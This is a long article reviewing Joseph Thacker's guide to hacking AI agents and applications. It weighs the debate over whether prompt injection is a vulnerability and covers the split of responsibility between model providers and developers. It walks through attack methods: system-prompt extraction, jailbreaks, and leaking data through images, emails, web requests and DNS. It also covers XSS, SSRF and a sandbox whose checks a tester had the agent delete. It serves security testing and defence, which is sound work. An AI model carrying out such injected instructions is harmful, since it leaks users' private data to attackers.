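# Joseph Thacker's guide "How to Hack AI Agents and Applications"

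## The guide, its author and the parts of an AI application

*How to Hack AI Agents and Applications* is a long practical guide to finding security flaws in software that uses a language model. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher who works under the name rez0, published it on his blog on 25 February 2025. A language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Thacker limits the guide to applications that use such models "as a feature", such as a carmaker's support chatbot or an agent that reads server logs and opens tickets for the errors it finds. The guide is mostly about the software around the model, with only a small part on what the model itself will or won't say.

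People often asked Thacker how to hack AI applications, and he knew of no single full guide to send them, so he wrote one. He launched it in a newsletter issue, also titled *How to Hack AI Agents and Applications* (2025), where he called it a "zero-to-hero" guide and recommended it to both testers and developers, since it covers defences as well as attacks. The guide does not quite start from zero, because it mostly links to other people's courses for the basics of language models and assumes some skill in testing web applications. Thacker suggests that readers without that skill start with Hacker101 or PortSwigger's Web Security Academy.

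### Thacker and his earlier writing

Thacker is a full-time bug bounty hunter who says he has submitted more than 1,400 vulnerabilities through the platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd. A bug bounty programme pays outside researchers for reporting security flaws. It first triages their reports, sorting them into valid, invalid and duplicate.

In *we built a hackbot*, Thacker (2026) reported how triage turned out for 126 findings from an automated hacking agent that he and a friend ran in the first half of that year. Programmes had accepted or were still reviewing 77, had closed 35 as duplicates, and had marked 14 as informative or not applicable. More than a quarter were therefore real flaws that somebody else had reported first, and a duplicate usually earns its finder nothing. Duplicates are a particular source of frustration with AI bugs. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker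 (2025) complained that some programme managers merge reports simply because they all mention prompt injection (roughly, untrusted text that a model treats as instructions), although the bugs are different and need different fixes.

Thacker worked in AI engineering before he became a full-time bug bounty hunter. *AI Consulting Launch and Insane AI Security Resources*, from September 2024, gives his occupation as Principal AI Engineer. The following January he left AppOmni, a company that secures online business software, to hunt for bounties and co-host the Critical Thinking Bug Bounty Podcast, as he announced in *Huge Life Update and The Best of 2024*. The guide came out just over five weeks later. Some of its material dates from those weeks, when Thacker found several ways to trigger ordinary web vulnerabilities through a model.

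The guide's ideas go back to Thacker's first post on the subject, *Prompt Injection Attacks and Mitigations* (2023), which grew out of his preparation for a HackerOne press panel that April. In it he warned that he was "no expert in language models". Four months later he wrote a primer for developers, *PIPE* (2023), short for Prompt Injection Primer for Engineers. He announced it in *Bringing clarity to questions about Prompt Injection Security* (2023) as an answer to three questions: where the risk lies, what an attack would look like, and how to prevent one.

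The main argument of *PIPE* is that prompt injection endangers an application only if untrusted input can reach the model and the application has "impactful functionality", meaning access to sensitive data or the power to change something, such as a user's permissions. Thacker allowed one exception, since untrusted input alone is enough to deceive the user. Developers answer questions about who can use the feature, what outside text it takes in and what it can do, and each answer points to a type of risk. The method in the 2025 guide developed from a four-step outline for testers at the end of *PIPE*.

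Thacker reworked that outline for hunters in *The Promptfather*, an article he wrote for Bugcrowd while at AppOmni. Most of what he saw online about prompt injection dealt with jailbreaking, and he wanted something practical. The article mainly adds a discussion of how data gets out of an application. He argued that a hunter who controls a model's answer has not necessarily shown any harm, and often needs a way to get private data back to the attacker.

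The statement that no full guide existed is accurate, but much of the guide's framework had been in place since 2023. The 2025 text is far broader, with tables that pair each attack with the flaw behind it, an account of which party has to fix what, and sections on images, voice and invisible characters. It also covers cases that *PIPE* excluded, such as a chatbot promising a refund it should not, though Thacker hesitates to call these vulnerabilities and settles on "flaws".

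Before publishing, Thacker had the top models of the day review and edit the draft. Most fixated on AI safety or on the standard top-ten lists from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that catalogues common software flaws. Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the exception and supplied two or three attack scenarios that he added to the guide. His complaint about the others rests on his earlier distinction between AI safety and AI application security, since safety advice is off topic for a draft about application security. In *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues*, Thacker (2023) defines AI safety as keeping a model from producing harmful content, such as bomb-making instructions or racist remarks, and AI application security as preventing vulnerabilities in the software, which often arise when developers add functions to a model.

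Thacker blamed limited training data, which is a plausible guess, but the episode is only one writer's impression of one draft. It is also a poor guide to later models. In the story of the hackbot, Thacker's partner says that their agents had only sped up the work until Claude 4.6, when they began to find bugs independently.

### The three steps

Thacker lays out three steps: understand current models, get comfortable using and steering them, and study the attack scenarios. He says the first two are mostly guidance and links. He considers the third the new material, and it takes up most of the text.

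The first step is to gain a decent understanding of how models work and then move on. The second is to practice a lot. Thacker advises using a model in some small way for every task of the day and trying to break it, for example by making it contradict itself, making it output strange Unicode characters, or hiding a secret in its instructions and trying to extract it. This practice is useful because a tester later has to get a model to produce a particular piece of code or request a particular action, and there is no fixed command for that. He also recommends building a simple AI application, because someone who has built one can more easily guess how other people built theirs.

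Jailbreaking belongs to this second step. The guide defines a jailbreak as getting a model to produce output that goes against the wishes or policy of the application's developer. A partial jailbreak works in some situations, a universal one works in all of them, and a transferable one works across different models. The most valuable jailbreaks are therefore both universal and transferable. Thacker notes that such jailbreaks have existed but is not sure they always will.

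Thacker's definition of a jailbreak depends on the developer's policy, and people can disagree about what a policy forbids. In June 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) relayed the security specialist Katie Moussouris's account of the "jailbreak" that had led to an export-control ban on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. She confirmed that it amounted to asking the model to fix code. Under Thacker's definition, that counts as a jailbreak only if the developer had prohibited such help.

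Bounty programmes seldom pay for jailbreaks unless they have asked for them. Thacker explains that most AI applications run on another company's model. The application's developer can filter some of what users type but cannot fix the model, so Thacker classes jailbreaks as a model safety issue rather than an application security issue. This classification is slightly awkward because the policy that a jailbreak violates may be the application developer's own, but it helps bounty hunters predict how triage will handle a report.

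### One request through an email assistant

Knowing what happens between a question and its answer helps show where an attack could enter. Thacker uses the example of an application that lets people chat with their email. Suppose a user types, "What does my accountant need from me this week, and can you tell her she will have it by Friday?"

The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model, in place before the user types anything and usually hidden from the user. In this case, the instructions might be to answer only questions about mail, keep a polite tone, and choose from a short list of available actions. The application puts the system prompt and the user's question into the context, which is all the text, whoever wrote it, that the model has to work from when it writes a response. Because the system prompt is in the context, users can often get the model to repeat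 it. Thacker encourages testers to try this because the system prompt tends to reveal what the application can do, which they may not otherwise know.

The model still has no information about the accountant, so the application has to look up relevant documents and add them to the context before the model answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the version Thacker describes, the system runs a similarity search over a vector database, which stores each document as a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The application converts the question into numbers in the same way and fetches the closest matches. Here these might be four emails from the accountant, a newsletter about tax deadlines, and a message from a stranger with "invoice" in the subject line. The search ranks texts by their similarity to the question and does not check whether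 the sender is trustworthy.

Commercial assistants do much the same. Microsoft calls the step "grounding" in its Copilot assistant, and its support page *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists emails, files, chats, meetings, the web and attached content among the sources. Microsoft says Copilot can access only data that the user already has permission to see. This usefully limits whose data can leak into an answer, but it doesn't exclude the stranger's email, because the user has permission to see everything in their own inbox.

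The model can output a tool call instead of an answer. A tool call is a request that the application do something, such as fetch a page or send an email. If one of the accountant's emails points to a checklist on her firm's website, for example, the model can request that page, and ordinary code in the application fetches it. In the most common arrangement, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, the model returns the name of a tool and a set of arguments, and the application extracts the arguments and runs the operation. Any check on whether the request is sensible therefore has to be in the application's code.

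The application adds the fetched page to the context and runs the model again. *Agentic AI and Security*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes a conversation with a model as one document that keeps growing as the user and the model add text and the application adds the results of tool calls. On the second run, the model might issue another tool call to send the accountant a message promising the papers by Friday. On the third, it writes a summary for the user.

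Finally, the application displays the output. It may process the text first; Microsoft lists security, compliance and "responsible AI" checks at this stage. Many applications then convert the text from markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, into HTML, the language of web pages. If the output contains the address of an image, the user's browser may contact that address to load the image without the user clicking anything.

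By the time the model wrote its summary, the context held text from a surprising number of hands:

| Text in the context | Who wrote it | Could an outsider have written it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer | No |
| The question | The user | Only if the user pasted in text from elsewhere |
| Retrieved emails | Anyone who has the user's address | Yes |
| The fetched web page | Whoever controls the website | Yes |
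| Earlier tool calls | The model | Indirectly, by steering the model |

Other applications have entry points that are easier to overlook. In *PIPE*, Thacker mentions error logs and user profile fields, such as an address or a title.

The table sorts the text by author, but the model can't do so reliably. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model predicts the next token from all the text so far and draws no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Developers label the parts, for example as the system prompt or the content of an email, and train models to give the developer's text priority. These measures reduce the risk but don't create a firm boundary. A passage that Willison posted in June 2026 attributes the problem to models' lack of genuine role perception,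 the ability to tell which party a piece of text comes from, and predicts endless "whack-a-mole" for defenders until models have it. The stranger with the invoice can therefore phrase a line of the email as an order to the assistant, and the model may carry it out.

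## What counts as prompt injection, and who must fix it

Thacker defines prompt injection as "when untrusted data enters an AI system", which is much broader than the usual example of an invoice email from a stranger. By this definition, an application is free of the risk only if all the data it gives its model is fully vetted. That rules out chat, web pages, email and nearly everything else that makes these products useful.

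Thacker concedes that the definition confuses security people, who know the word "injection" from SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something else, such as a name. A chat box is meant to take instructions, so typing instructions into it hardly looks like injection. He thinks the word fits best when the text arrives indirectly, for instance on a web page that the application fetches.

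A few applications come close to the safe case. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes one in *CWE-1427*, its entry for prompt injection. The application takes two catalogue numbers from the user and asks a model to explain how the two weaknesses differ. If the application's code accepts only input in the format of a catalogue number, an attacker can't insert an instruction.

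For everything else, the risk is a matter of degree, and Thacker judges it by how likely untrusted data is to get in and how much impact it can have downstream. A chatbot without tools scores very low on both, because a user would have to paste in malicious text and the worst result is that the output misleads that user. An application that reads server logs and opens tickets for errors scores low on likelihood, because somebody would have to trigger an error containing the malicious text, but high on impact, because the attacker can then create tickets inside the company.

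These ratings use a narrower meaning of "untrusted" than the definition does. Under the definition, everything a user types is untrusted data, so the chatbot should get the highest likelihood rating. Its low rating makes sense only if the scale measures the chance that someone other than the user wrote the text. The log reader's "low" rating is also debatable, because anyone who can reach a public website can deliberately cause an error and can often choose some of the text that gets logged.

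Still, the scales are more useful than the definition because they let a developer reassess the two conditions in *PIPE*, untrusted input and impactful functionality, with every new feature. For example, web browsing raises the likelihood, and displaying images from the model's output raises the impact because an image's URL can carry private data to an attacker's server.

### Hard cases

Read literally, the definition makes a newsletter containing only tax deadlines prompt injection once it enters the context. Thacker doesn't use the term that way, since he considers the log reader injected only if the error contains malicious text. The definition is better read as a description of exposure, the condition in which an attack becomes possible.

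*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, classes an attack as prompt injection only if an attacker's text overrides the instructions of the application or its user, so the newsletter doesn't count. In his series of posts *Prompt injection*, Willison uses the term only for attacks on applications that combine trusted and untrusted text. He named it in 2022 after SQL injection, which relies on the same kind of combination.

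The broad definition does have one advantage, which is that it covers attacks a developer would miss by asking only whether someone could slip in a malicious instruction. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to unpack an archive and run a program that silently loaded a file he had planted in the archive. Willison, in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, first treated this as prompt injection, but three days later he accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed a malicious instruction. The attack therefore falls outside the narrower definitions but inside Thacker's. The fix is to run the agent in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the machine, and to restrict its network access.

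It is less clear why Thacker labels two of his other examples as prompt injection, and he doesn't explain. In one, a user asks a carmaker's chatbot for a truck for one dollar and the chatbot agrees. In the other, an image generator produces nudity that its developer forbids. Both fit his definition of a jailbreak exactly, since the output goes against the developer's wishes. The most likely reason for his label is that he treats whatever a user types as untrusted data, which would make every jailbreak typed into a chat box a prompt injection too. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems also class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

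Damianakis and Psounis draw a distinction that handles these cases better. For them, a jailbreak attacks the model's safety training, while an injection overrides an instruction that the application or user supplied. The two can overlap. One of their examples of an injection is forcing a support bot to recommend a competitor. The truck is also an injection, provided the carmaker had given the chatbot some instruction to override. With the images, getting past a refusal to show nudity is a jailbreak if the refusal comes from the model's training and an injection if it comes from the system prompt, and a tester on the outside often can't tell which. Thacker also lists an airline chatbot that says a customer is entitled to a refund. That may be neither, because a customer who asks for a refund and gets a wrong answer hasn't attacked anything.

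The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters when a company buys protection. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may block a request for a napalm recipe but let through an email that asks the assistant to forward the latest sales figures, a request that looks harmless out of context.

Two other entries seem misfiled. Thacker's table of prompt injection "as a vulnerability itself" has five rows, and in three he says that no complete fix exists. The other two are a sandbox escape, in which the attacker has the model run code that breaks out of its sealed environment, and a request to internal servers, in which the model's browsing tool fetches credentials from an address that only the company's own machines should reach. Thacker gives ordinary fixes for both, better sandboxing for the first and blocking internal addresses for the second. He also lists both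 under traditional web vulnerabilities in his methodology.

Thacker also applies his own test unevenly. He calls the truck a "flaw" rather than a vulnerability because, in information security, "a vulnerability would have a fix". By that standard, the two fixable entries in his table are vulnerabilities, but not prompt injection vulnerabilities, and the three unfixable ones don't belong in a table of vulnerabilities. MITRE handles a similar case more neatly. In that case, prompt injection made a service fetch data from an arbitrary address, and MITRE records the flaw as a chain of two weaknesses, each with its own catalogue number.

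### Vulnerability or delivery mechanism

Thacker stresses that prompt injection can be a vulnerability itself or only the delivery mechanism for a more traditional one. If a user asks a chatbot for another customer's records and gets them, the flaw is a missing permission check, and the prompt is only the means of exploiting it. Thacker treats the injection itself as the flaw when one user plants text in a shared object and another user's assistant follows it.

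Nine months later, on 24 November 2025, Thacker moved most of the second group into the first. Many people in security, he wrote, had treated prompt injection as a stand-alone vulnerability that somebody could fix, and he included himself. His new argument runs as follows:

1. An application that reads outside content may be unable to avoid injection. Rules in the system prompt and markers around outside text help, and developers should use them, but attackers can usually get past both.
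2. The injected text does harm through whatever the application lets the model's output do.
3. Developers can restrict what the output does. Thacker describes three bugs in an email assistant that start from almost the same malicious message and need three different fixes.
4. The root cause of a bug is the part whose repair stops the harm. Thacker doesn't state this premise, but his conclusion depends on it.

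Thacker concludes that in around 95% of cases the real vulnerability is what the application allows the model to do. He doesn't derive the figure from a count, and his examples are bugs he found himself. Bounty hunters look for bugs that programmes will pay for, so the figure probably describes bounty reports better than prompt injection in general.

Thacker makes an exception for applications that let a model make critical decisions on outside text without oversight, such as an AI that screens security logs, because there the wrong answer is itself the harm. This group may be larger than the remaining 5% suggests. He describes a website with hidden instructions for a shopping assistant to recommend only one brand. The user gets bad advice, and there is no email, image or tool call for a developer to block. Summaries and recommendations are among the most common uses of these models, even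 if bug hunters rarely earn a bounty for distorting one.

For data leaks, though, later evidence supports Thacker. Anthropic had designed Claude's web tool to open only addresses that the user typed or that a search returned, so that an attacker couldn't get the model to put private data into an invented address. In July 2026 Willison described a hole that Ayush Paul had found. The tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched, so a malicious site could offer a link for each letter of the alphabet and get Claude to spell out the user's name by choosing among them. Anthropic closed the leak by removing the tool's ability to follow such links, without having to make the model harder to fool.

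MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry on applications that fail to check a model's output, also offers some support. It describes prompt injection as "an attack that works against many different weaknesses". MITRE adds that many real cases look like typical injection flaws in which the dangerous input comes from a model. They resemble "second-order" SQL injection, where an application stores an attacker's text and later builds it into a database command.

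### Miessler's reply

Daniel Miessler, a security writer and friend of Thacker who had already debated the question with him, replied a day later in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (Miessler, 2025). He first makes the best case he can for the opposing view, using the analogy of a hose that carries poisoned water into a garden. The hose is the delivery mechanism, the poison is the attack, and the plants' susceptibility to it is the vulnerability. He finds this argument "pretty compelling" but thinks it leaves out the total risk to the system.

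Thacker's favourite analogy is the Pope, who has to walk among thousands of people. A blowgun or a punch would be an attack, while his closeness to the crowd is a vulnerability, even though his job requires it and his guards have to accept it. Similarly, an application built on a language model has to take in human language, which can contain commands. A company may accept that vulnerability, but it should still count it among its risks.

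Miessler then argues that anyone who accepts SQL injection as a vulnerability should accept prompt injection as one too, because both come from confusing instructions with data. Nobody in security calls SQL injection "just an attack vector". It has its own entry in MITRE's catalogue because the database can't tell the structure of a query from the data a user supplied.

Miessler's last argument is that the label affects which solutions people look for. He says that calling the Pope's closeness to crowds a vulnerability keeps other options open, such as a body double or a hologram. Some would call the closeness mere "operational exposure" and say the vulnerability is poor screening or a lack of bulletproof glass. Similarly, engineers who accept that language models inherently have to take text stop looking for alternatives. If they call the inability to tell instructions from data a vulnerability,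 they might find new designs, such as the cryptographically signed instructions or hardware separation he suggests.

This argument is stronger than Thacker's post acknowledges. Each of Thacker's fixes blocks one attack path. A developer who later adds a new tool has to find and block another, because the weakness behind all the bugs is still there. A company that records only the individual bugs has no record of that shared weakness.

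Miessler's worry about research seems less justified, because model developers continue to work on the weakness whatever people call it. Willison reported in August 2026 on a test that Anthropic had commissioned. None of the 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in Claude Code's "auto mode", which checks the agent's actions. He wanted more independent confirmation before calling the problem solved, and Rehberger's archive attack on the same mode came out later that month.

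Thacker and Miessler agree on more than the titles of their pieces suggest. Both think that current models can't reliably separate instructions from data, expect companies to carry some of the risk for now, and want bounty reports to name a specific attack and its impact. Miessler explains that bounty programmes exist to deal with specific, acute problems, while a company's security engineers have to think about its overall risk. Thacker writes mainly for people involved in bounty programmes, and Miessler mainly for security engineers.

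Some of the remaining disagreement is over what "prompt injection" means. Thacker uses the term for something an attacker does, while Miessler uses it for the weakness that makes the attack possible. MITRE calls it an "attack-oriented term" and names the weakness separately, as a failure to neutralise input used in prompts. MITRE also says the weakness can exist independently or result from others, which is compatible with both views. The substantive disagreement is over whether the model's confusion deserves its own entry when every known way to exploit it has a fix. Miessler has the better case there, since the next way to exploit it is usually one that nobody has thought of. For a particular bug report, Thacker's approach is more useful because it shows the developer what to change.

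GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 19 vulnerabilities under MITRE's prompt injection entry. In one from August 2026, prompt injection bypassed the step where Amazon's Strands Agents Tools ask for consent before running a command. The record lists prompt injection as the problem, but the affected versions are those of the tools before 0.8.0, which suggests that Amazon fixed the consent step rather than a model.

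The essay *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (April 2025) predates both posts and takes a third position. It argues that successful injections demonstrate a design choice, because a more powerful agent is also a riskier one. Blocking one prompt achieves little when another will work the same day. The essay recommends that researchers share injections openly, as they do malware, and keep private disclosure for flaws in an agent's architecture. It agrees with Thacker about where the fixable flaws are, but its approach would leave bounty programmes with no reason to collect individual prompts.

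### How far the SQL comparison goes

Thacker also uses the SQL comparison to explain who must defend against prompt injection. A database vendor can provide parameterised queries, he writes, but the developer has to use them. With a parameterised query, the developer sends the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the user's text separately. The command is already fixed, so the database can only treat the text as a value. If a user enters a database command as a surname, the database searches for that text as a surname instead of running it.

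Language models have no equivalent. Miessler concedes this in a note to his reply and says it makes prompt injection "much worse" than SQL injection.

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks the difference makes it "dangerous" to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because developers who know SQL injection may expect to find one proper fix and then rely on it. He warns that a complete fix, which developers already have for SQL injection, may never exist for prompt injection. He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can repair the classic kind, but he argues that a language model will always be open to such tricks, so developers have to limit what it can do.

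A parameterised query always keeps commands separate from values in a database. The closest equivalent for models is the label that marks each part of the context with its source, or role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how well these labels work by training simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigned to a passage. The model treated the label as one clue among several, and the style of the text counted for more, so a command on a web page could register as the user's words because it sounded like a user. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

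Miessler's comparison with SQL injection therefore holds for the cause of prompt injection but not for the remedy. David C agrees with Miessler that prompt injection is a class of vulnerability, and with Thacker on the remedy. The difference in remedies most weakens Thacker's own use of the comparison, because a developer hit by SQL injection today has usually neglected a tool that works, while no model provider offers anything as dependable against prompt injection.

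### Who is responsible for what

Thacker borrows his responsibility model from cloud computing. A company that rents servers from Amazon relies on Amazon to run the infrastructure, but has to secure the software and data that it puts there. In Thacker's version the model provider takes Amazon's place, and the application developer is the customer who builds on the rented service. The third party is the user. In shortened form, his division looks like this:

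| Area | Model provider | Application developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and basic abilities of the model | Main responsibility | Little control | None |
| Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection | Shared | Shared | None |
| Application code, permissions and tool calls | None | Main responsibility | Responsible use |
| Security of data in the application | Follows data-use policies | Main responsibility | Follows the employer's rules |
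| Filtering of input and output | Some basic filtering | Main responsibility | None |

In a jailbreak, a customer might persuade a shop's AI assistant to write instructions for making a weapon. No other customer's data has leaked, and the same trick may work on every other product built on that model. Like most developers, the shop can't fix the model it rents, so a lasting fix has to come from the provider. The shop's bounty programme therefore has little reason to pay, and Thacker directs hunters with such findings to the safety challenges that model providers run.

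Suppose a customer asks the same assistant about supplier discounts, and it answers from an internal price list that somebody added to its search index by mistake. The model is working as intended, because it is meant to answer from the documents it receives. A better model would leak the list too. Only the shop can remove the list from the index, so the shop must fix the bug, and the report should go to its bounty programme.

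The one-dollar truck falls between these cases. A model provider can't know what a carmaker charges, so the policy that the chatbot broke is the carmaker's, but the carmaker can't make the model follow it every time. The table's row on resistance makes both parties responsible without dividing the responsibility, so a programme manager could use it to send almost any injection report to the model provider. In the guide, Thacker advises hunters to explain in the report why the company has to fix the issue. His November revision gives them a firmer answer, because a report about what the application lets the output do belongs in the developer's rows.

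## How the guide tests an application

To test an application, Thacker first identifies its data sources, meaning any route by which text reaches the model's context. He then finds the sinks, meaning any route by which data can leave the application, such as a loaded image, a link or an email. Next he looks for traditional web vulnerabilities that he can reach through the model, and finally for flaws specific to AI features.

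Thacker doesn't explain the order, but it makes sense because most attacks on a user need a way in and a way out. A tester who knows both can tell whether an odd answer from the model is a security flaw or only a curiosity. Lynch and Harang (2025), of NVIDIA's AI red team, described the same path as the "Universal Antipattern" in *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference that August. Untrusted input enters a system, a component that an attacker can manipulate (such as a language model) processes it, and the result goes to a tool.

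The email assistant in Thacker's November 2025 post works as an example for all four steps. It summarises a user's mail, and some versions can also send mail or fetch web pages.

### Data sources

The first step is to find out what the assistant reads and whether an outsider can write any of it. Thacker starts by trying to get the system prompt. He then checks whether the model takes in websites, images, emails or retrieved documents, and whether his own account can change any of them. Outsiders can write some of what an email assistant reads, since anyone can email the user.

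A system prompt can reveal the developer's worries as well as the application's abilities. In *We hacked Y Combinator's AI agents*, Brandel (2025), who runs the security testing company Casco, describes a start-up whose prompt told its agent to run code at most once per turn. That rule was a reason to try running code more often. A tester can check which of these rules the application's code enforces and which are only requests to the model.

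The result of this step determines who the victim could be. If only the user can write to the context, an image that sends the user's mail to a server harms nobody, because the user chose the server. The user might still attack the developer or other customers through the assistant's tools, so the third step is worth doing even if the tester finds no outside text in the first.

### Sinks, and three leaks from one email

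A tester can find a sink without an attack by asking the model to display an image from a server the tester controls and checking whether the browser contacts it. If images don't load, Thacker tests links, which can carry the same data but require the user to click. He also looks for tools that can send data out, such as email. Once testers know which sinks work, they know what a malicious email should ask the model to do.

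A link can be useful to an attacker even though the user has to click it. Lynch and Harang describe an attack on Microsoft's Copilot in which a planted email contains instructions for the assistant to follow when someone asks about payroll. Copilot asks the user to sign in again, then returns a payroll link with the username and password in its address.

Thacker's three bugs all begin with an email containing a note to the AI. The user later asks for a summary of their inbox. Each note includes a request for a two-factor code (a one-time login code), and the notes differ only in where the assistant is told to send the summary.

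| Leak | How the summary gets out | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The assistant puts it in an image's address, and the user's browser contacts the attacker's server to load the image | Ask the user before loading outside content, or load images only from a few trusted domains |
| Outgoing email | The assistant emails it to the attacker | Have the user approve every outgoing message |
| Web request | The assistant fetches a page from the attacker's server, with the summary in the address | Remove web access, ask before each request, or fetch only addresses that the user supplied |

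Each fix leaves the other two leaks open because it acts on a different part of the system. The browser enforces the restriction on images through a content security policy, a list of permitted domains that the website sends with the page. Emails and web requests leave from the application's server, where that policy has no effect. Requiring approval for outgoing mail doesn't stop the image, because the browser loads it while displaying the answer. If a developer fixes only the leak in a bug report, the attacker can use another by changing one line of the email.

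Some of the fixes are also weaker than the post suggests. A list of trusted domains protects data only if attackers can't use anything on those domains to receive or forward it. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* describes SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Varonis disclosed in June 2026. Copilot's list included Bing, whose image search fetches any address it receives, so the browser contacted a trusted site, which passed the data on to the attacker. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* warns against approving a cloud provider's whole domain, because an attacker may be able to set up a server there.

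Letting the assistant open only addresses the user supplies is the most convenient of the three fixes for web requests, but developers tend to relax this rule. For example, Claude's web tool also accepted links from pages it had already fetched, a security hole that Willison described in July 2026. Thacker offers user approval as a fix for all three bugs, but people who see a request every few steps soon click "OK" without reading, a problem Willison calls confirmation fatigue.

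The guide's list of sinks is also short. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's name through the domain name system (DNS), and an attacker can hide data in that name. *Claude Code*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how text in untrusted code could make the agent leak a developer's keys through such lookups without asking for approval. Anthropic fixed the flaw in June 2025. The guide mentions DNS only in connection with terminal tools, so a tester who followed its second step literally would have tried images, links and email and missed the flaw.

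### Web vulnerabilities reached through the model

In the third step, the tester looks for ordinary web bugs that an attacker can now reach through the model. They arise when the application uses the model's output without checking it, or when a tool carries out the model's requests without checking them.

The first kind is insecure output handling, which means displaying or executing a model's output as if it were trusted. The usual result is cross-site scripting (XSS), where an attacker's script runs in another person's browser as part of the website and can act with that person's login. In the email assistant, a stranger could send a message that instructs the model to include a script in its summary. If the page inserts the summary unchanged, the user's browser runs the script. The missing control is code that converts such output to harmless text before the browser receives it.

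Thacker notes that the attacker also needs a way to make the model answer another user, because a script in the attacker's own chat runs only in the attacker's browser. For the email assistant, sending an email is enough. For other applications, he suggests cross-site request forgery (CSRF), where a malicious page causes a visitor's browser to send a request to a site where they are logged in. The request could start a conversation containing the attacker's text. This works if the application doesn't check that the request came from its own pages. In a variant called blind XSS, the script runs somewhere the attacker can't see, such as the browser of an administrator reading stored chats.

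Making output harmless is harder when the application converts markdown to HTML. The application needs some HTML to show headings and links, so it has to keep the safe parts and remove the rest. Thacker calls this conversion an "untapped research area". He gives no example, although he mentions some findings from the researcher Kevin Mizu that he might share one day.

SearchLeak is a good example from sixteen months later. Copilot had a sanitiser that was supposed to wrap the output in a code block so that the browser would display it as plain text. But the answer appeared on the screen while the model was still writing it, and according to trackr.live the browser loaded the image before the sanitiser had finished. The attacker didn't need to plant an email, because the instruction was in a link to Copilot's search page, which passed the search text to the model. The case shows that testers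 should watch an answer as it arrives as well as when it is complete, though one case doesn't prove that markdown conversion is the "goldmine" Thacker predicted.

The second kind of bug is tool abuse. Casco's tests are the best evidence for this part of the guide. In April 2025, Brandel tested 16 publicly accessible agents from the spring batch of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and compromised seven, each in under 30 minutes. He gave more detail in a talk, *How we hacked YC Spring 2025 batch's AI agents* (Brandel, 2025).

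**Cross-user data access.** In this flaw, a tool returns a record to anyone who supplies its identifier, without checking whether they are allowed to see it. Web testers call this an insecure direct object reference. One start-up's agent had a tool that looked up people by user ID, and Brandel found a user's ID in the address bar in the company's demonstration video. The tool returned that person's email address and other details, along with identifiers for chats and documents that opened further records. The server checked that the caller had logged in but not that the caller was allowed to see the record. When he asked start-ups why such checks were missing, he found they commonly assumed that an agent should have a server's broad permissions because it runs on a server. He recommends giving the agent only the permissions of the person using it.

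In an AI application, SQL injection can reach the database through a tool call. Parameterised queries prevent this when the model fills in only a value, but not when the tool lets it write whole commands. Thacker describes the second case when he suggests instructing a chatbot with database access to run malicious queries. The database itself then has to restrict each user to their own rows, whatever command it receives. None of the three cases that Brandel published is a SQL injection.

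**Requests to internal servers.** In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to contact an address it shouldn't, often a machine that outsiders can't reach. Brandel found a version of this in a tool that created databases from a template in a private code repository. The model supplied the repository's address, and when Brandel substituted his own, the tool sent the company's credentials with the request. He used them to download the company's private code. His blog post adds that an attacker's template could secretly copy new users' data to a table that only the attacker sees. Blocking internal addresses wouldn't stop this version of SSRF. The tool needed a fixed list of allowed destinations, and code that attaches credentials only to requests sent to them.

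**Code execution.** Some assistants write and run small programs, such as to do a calculation. The missing control is a sandbox that the program can't change or leave. One start-up had built its own sandbox, which accepted only Python and blocked dangerous functions, but the agent could overwrite the file that contained the security checks. Brandel had the agent remove them. He then obtained an access token from the cloud provider's internal service, which gave him access to a database with all of the company's customer data. Lynch and Harang give another example, PandasAI, which answers questions about data by writing Python. It ran that code directly on the host machine. Thacker warns hunters that many sandboxes are hard to escape, which is fair advice for large companies but was too pessimistic for this start-up.

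These results need some caution. Casco sells this kind of testing and wanted a striking headline for its launch. Brandel chose agents that happened to be live, and he doesn't define what counted as a compromise. Seven out of 16 is therefore evidence that such flaws were common among very young companies in early 2025, but little evidence about AI applications in general. The tests support the guide's third step, but in the published cases he typed his requests to the agents directly, so those cases don't show whether a planted email would have worked.

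Two more of Thacker's entries don't require injection. An attacker can run up the developer's bill by repeating expensive requests, so the application needs rate limits. The developer may also have left an access key in the web page's source instead of keeping it on the server.

### Flaws specific to AI features

The fourth step overlaps with the first two because images and audio are data sources, and link previews are sinks. Thacker lists markdown images in both the second and fourth steps. The fourth step works best as a checklist of sources, sinks and combinations that an experienced web tester might not think of.

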